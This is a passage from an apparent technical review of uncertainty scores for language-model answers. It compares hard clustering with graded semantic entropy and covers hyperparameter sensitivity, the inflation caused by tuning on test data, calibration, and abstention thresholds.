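| Bandwidth $\sigma$, Falcon 7B | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.705–0.770 |
| Bandwidth $\sigma$, Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.771–0.792 |
| $\tau$, Phi-3-mini | 0.1 to 100 | 0.832–0.838 |
| $\tau$, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 to 100 | 0.830–0.832 |
| Encoder chosen as the starting point for training | Six encoders | 0.750–0.759 |
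| Margin in the encoder's training loss | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.749–0.765 |

The rows come from different experiments, so only the widths of the ranges can be compared. The cut-off for hard clusters had the widest range, which supports using graded scores. But the bandwidth that Sankalpana and colleagues tuned also mattered considerably for some models.

The small effect of $\tau$ is surprising because $\tau$ has nearly the same function as the bandwidth. Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy converts a similarity $f$ into $\exp(f/\tau)$. Apart from a constant factor of $e^{1/\tau}$, which doesn't affect how the questions rank, this equals $\exp(-(1-f)/\tau)$. The embedding graph converts a cosine $c$ into $\exp(-(1-c)/\sigma^2)$, which has the same form with $\tau = \sigma^2$. The best bandwidth, $\sigma = 0.1$, therefore corresponds to $\tau = 0.01$, a tenth of the smallest value Nguyen and colleagues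 tried.

The similarities going into the formulas also differ. Nguyen and colleagues used word overlap, and short answers often match exactly or share no words. If nearly every similarity is 0 or 1, changing $\tau$ has little effect on how the questions rank. Embedding cosines tend to lie close together, so the bandwidth determines which small differences count. The result for $\tau$ may therefore not hold with another comparison function.

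Tuning the diffusion time made little difference for Nikitin and colleagues, but their default suits ten answers and a particular scale of edge weights.

Training the encoder mattered much more than the choice of starting encoder. Even the weakest of the six trained encoders did better than the best untrained one. The choice of training examples also mattered. When Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder only on matching pairs, with no wrong answers to push away, its AUROC fell from 0.679 to 0.650.

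### Why tuning on test data inflates results

Choosing the best of several settings by their scores on the test questions tends to overstate how good that setting is, because its score is partly luck. Suppose seven settings are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test has 500 right and 500 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.014. If the errors were independent, the best of the seven would look about 0.019 better than it is, on average. But all the settings are scored on the same answers, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 0.006, which is still as large as some published differences between methods.

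A second problem is unequal tuning, because a method adjusted to the test data has an advantage over one that keeps its default settings, even if chance plays no part. Hoche and colleagues kept the cut-off for hard clusters at 0.5, although 0.7 did better, to avoid choosing a setting based on the evaluation results. For the original kernel language entropy, they used the settings that worked best, which makes the comparison a harder test of their encoder.

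A bandwidth of 0.1 was best for all six of Sankalpana and colleagues' models, so selecting it on five and testing on the sixth would have led to the same choice. Chance was therefore probably not the main problem with their bandwidth, but the result doesn't show that 0.1 suits other embedding models or kinds of question.

The remedy is to choose settings on separate labelled questions, but a small set can reveal only large differences. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045. A set this size may be enough to rule out a very poor cut-off, but not to choose between values of $\tau$ whose AUROCs differ by 0.006.

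### What a user can read from a score

A system can show a user its clusters, for example by reporting that nine answers to the Titanic question gave 1912 and one gave 1913. The eigenvalues behind the graded score (0.811, 0.089 and 0.1) don't correspond to answers in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the kernels in kernel language entropy.

An entropy is easier to read after taking its exponential, which turns the Titanic score of 0.615 into an effective number of 1.85 answers. Nikitin and colleagues mention that other researchers use the exponential of von Neumann entropy to measure the diversity of samples. Users can't tell from this number which answers disagree, but they can from each answer's average similarity to the sample, which is very low for "1913". A system can also decide with a graded score and show clusters as an explanation, but the two may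 not always agree.

The meaning of a score depends on the encoder. If one encoder gave two incompatible years a similarity of 0.9 and another gave them 0.45, answers split evenly between the years would have a von Neumann entropy of 0.199 with the first encoder and 0.588 with the second. A system that declines to answer when entropy is above 0.4 would answer with the first encoder and decline with the second, even though the model's sampled answers are the same.

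Entropy also depends on the number of samples. Ten completely different answers have an entropy of 2.303, and twenty have 2.996. Dividing each by its maximum makes both 1, but it doesn't correct the heat kernel's other dependence on the number of answers.

Converting scores into probabilities requires labelled data. Hoche and colleagues used separate questions to fit a conversion for each method, then measured the remaining calibration error. With NLI, this error was 0.146 for the heat kernel and 0.195 for discrete semantic entropy (averaged here over the six datasets). With the trained encoder, the figures were 0.142 and 0.140. Grading therefore improved calibration only with NLI, the weaker comparison function, although it improved AUROC with both.

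### Moving the threshold to the final decision

A system based on hard clusters uses one threshold to decide whether two answers mean the same thing and another to decide whether the final uncertainty score is low enough to give an answer. A system based on graded scores needs only the second threshold.

Graded scores are less sensitive than hard clustering to small changes in one similarity. If the similarity between "1912" and "April 1912" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, hard clustering with a cut-off of 0.5 lowers the Titanic score from 0.943 to 0.325, but similarity-sensitive entropy only falls from 0.587 to 0.575. A system that answers only when the score is below 0.7 would switch from declining to answering under hard clustering, but would answer in both cases using similarity-sensitive entropy.

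With graded scores, the system still uses a threshold to decide whether to answer. If that threshold were 0.58, the same small change would turn a refusal into an answer. Borderline cases remain, but the system no longer rounds each similarity before combining them, so small independent errors can partly cancel out, though a consistent bias, such as rating all years as alike, does not.

Graded scores also give developers more choice about how many questions to reject. Ten answers can be grouped into clusters with only 42 combinations of sizes, so discrete semantic entropy has at most 42 possible values. If 60% of questions have a score of zero, no threshold can select the most certain half. Graded scores usually produce fewer ties, although two questions still tie if the model gives each one the same answer ten times. Breaking ties is useful only if the small differences in similarity help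 predict errors.

Developers can set the final threshold without labelled answers, but it then gives no information about the error rate. For their probes, Kossen and colleagues split scores into high and low groups, using the threshold that kept scores as close as possible to their group's average. This separates uncertain questions from certain ones, but the low group may still contain too many wrong answers for a particular use. Conformal calibration uses labelled answers, but Karimi and colleagues' version doesn't limit the error rate either.

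To control the error rate among accepted answers, developers have to measure it, and measure it again when they change the model, the encoder or the number of samples. If 20 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 14%. Narrowing that range takes the same number of labelled answers whether the score is hard or graded.
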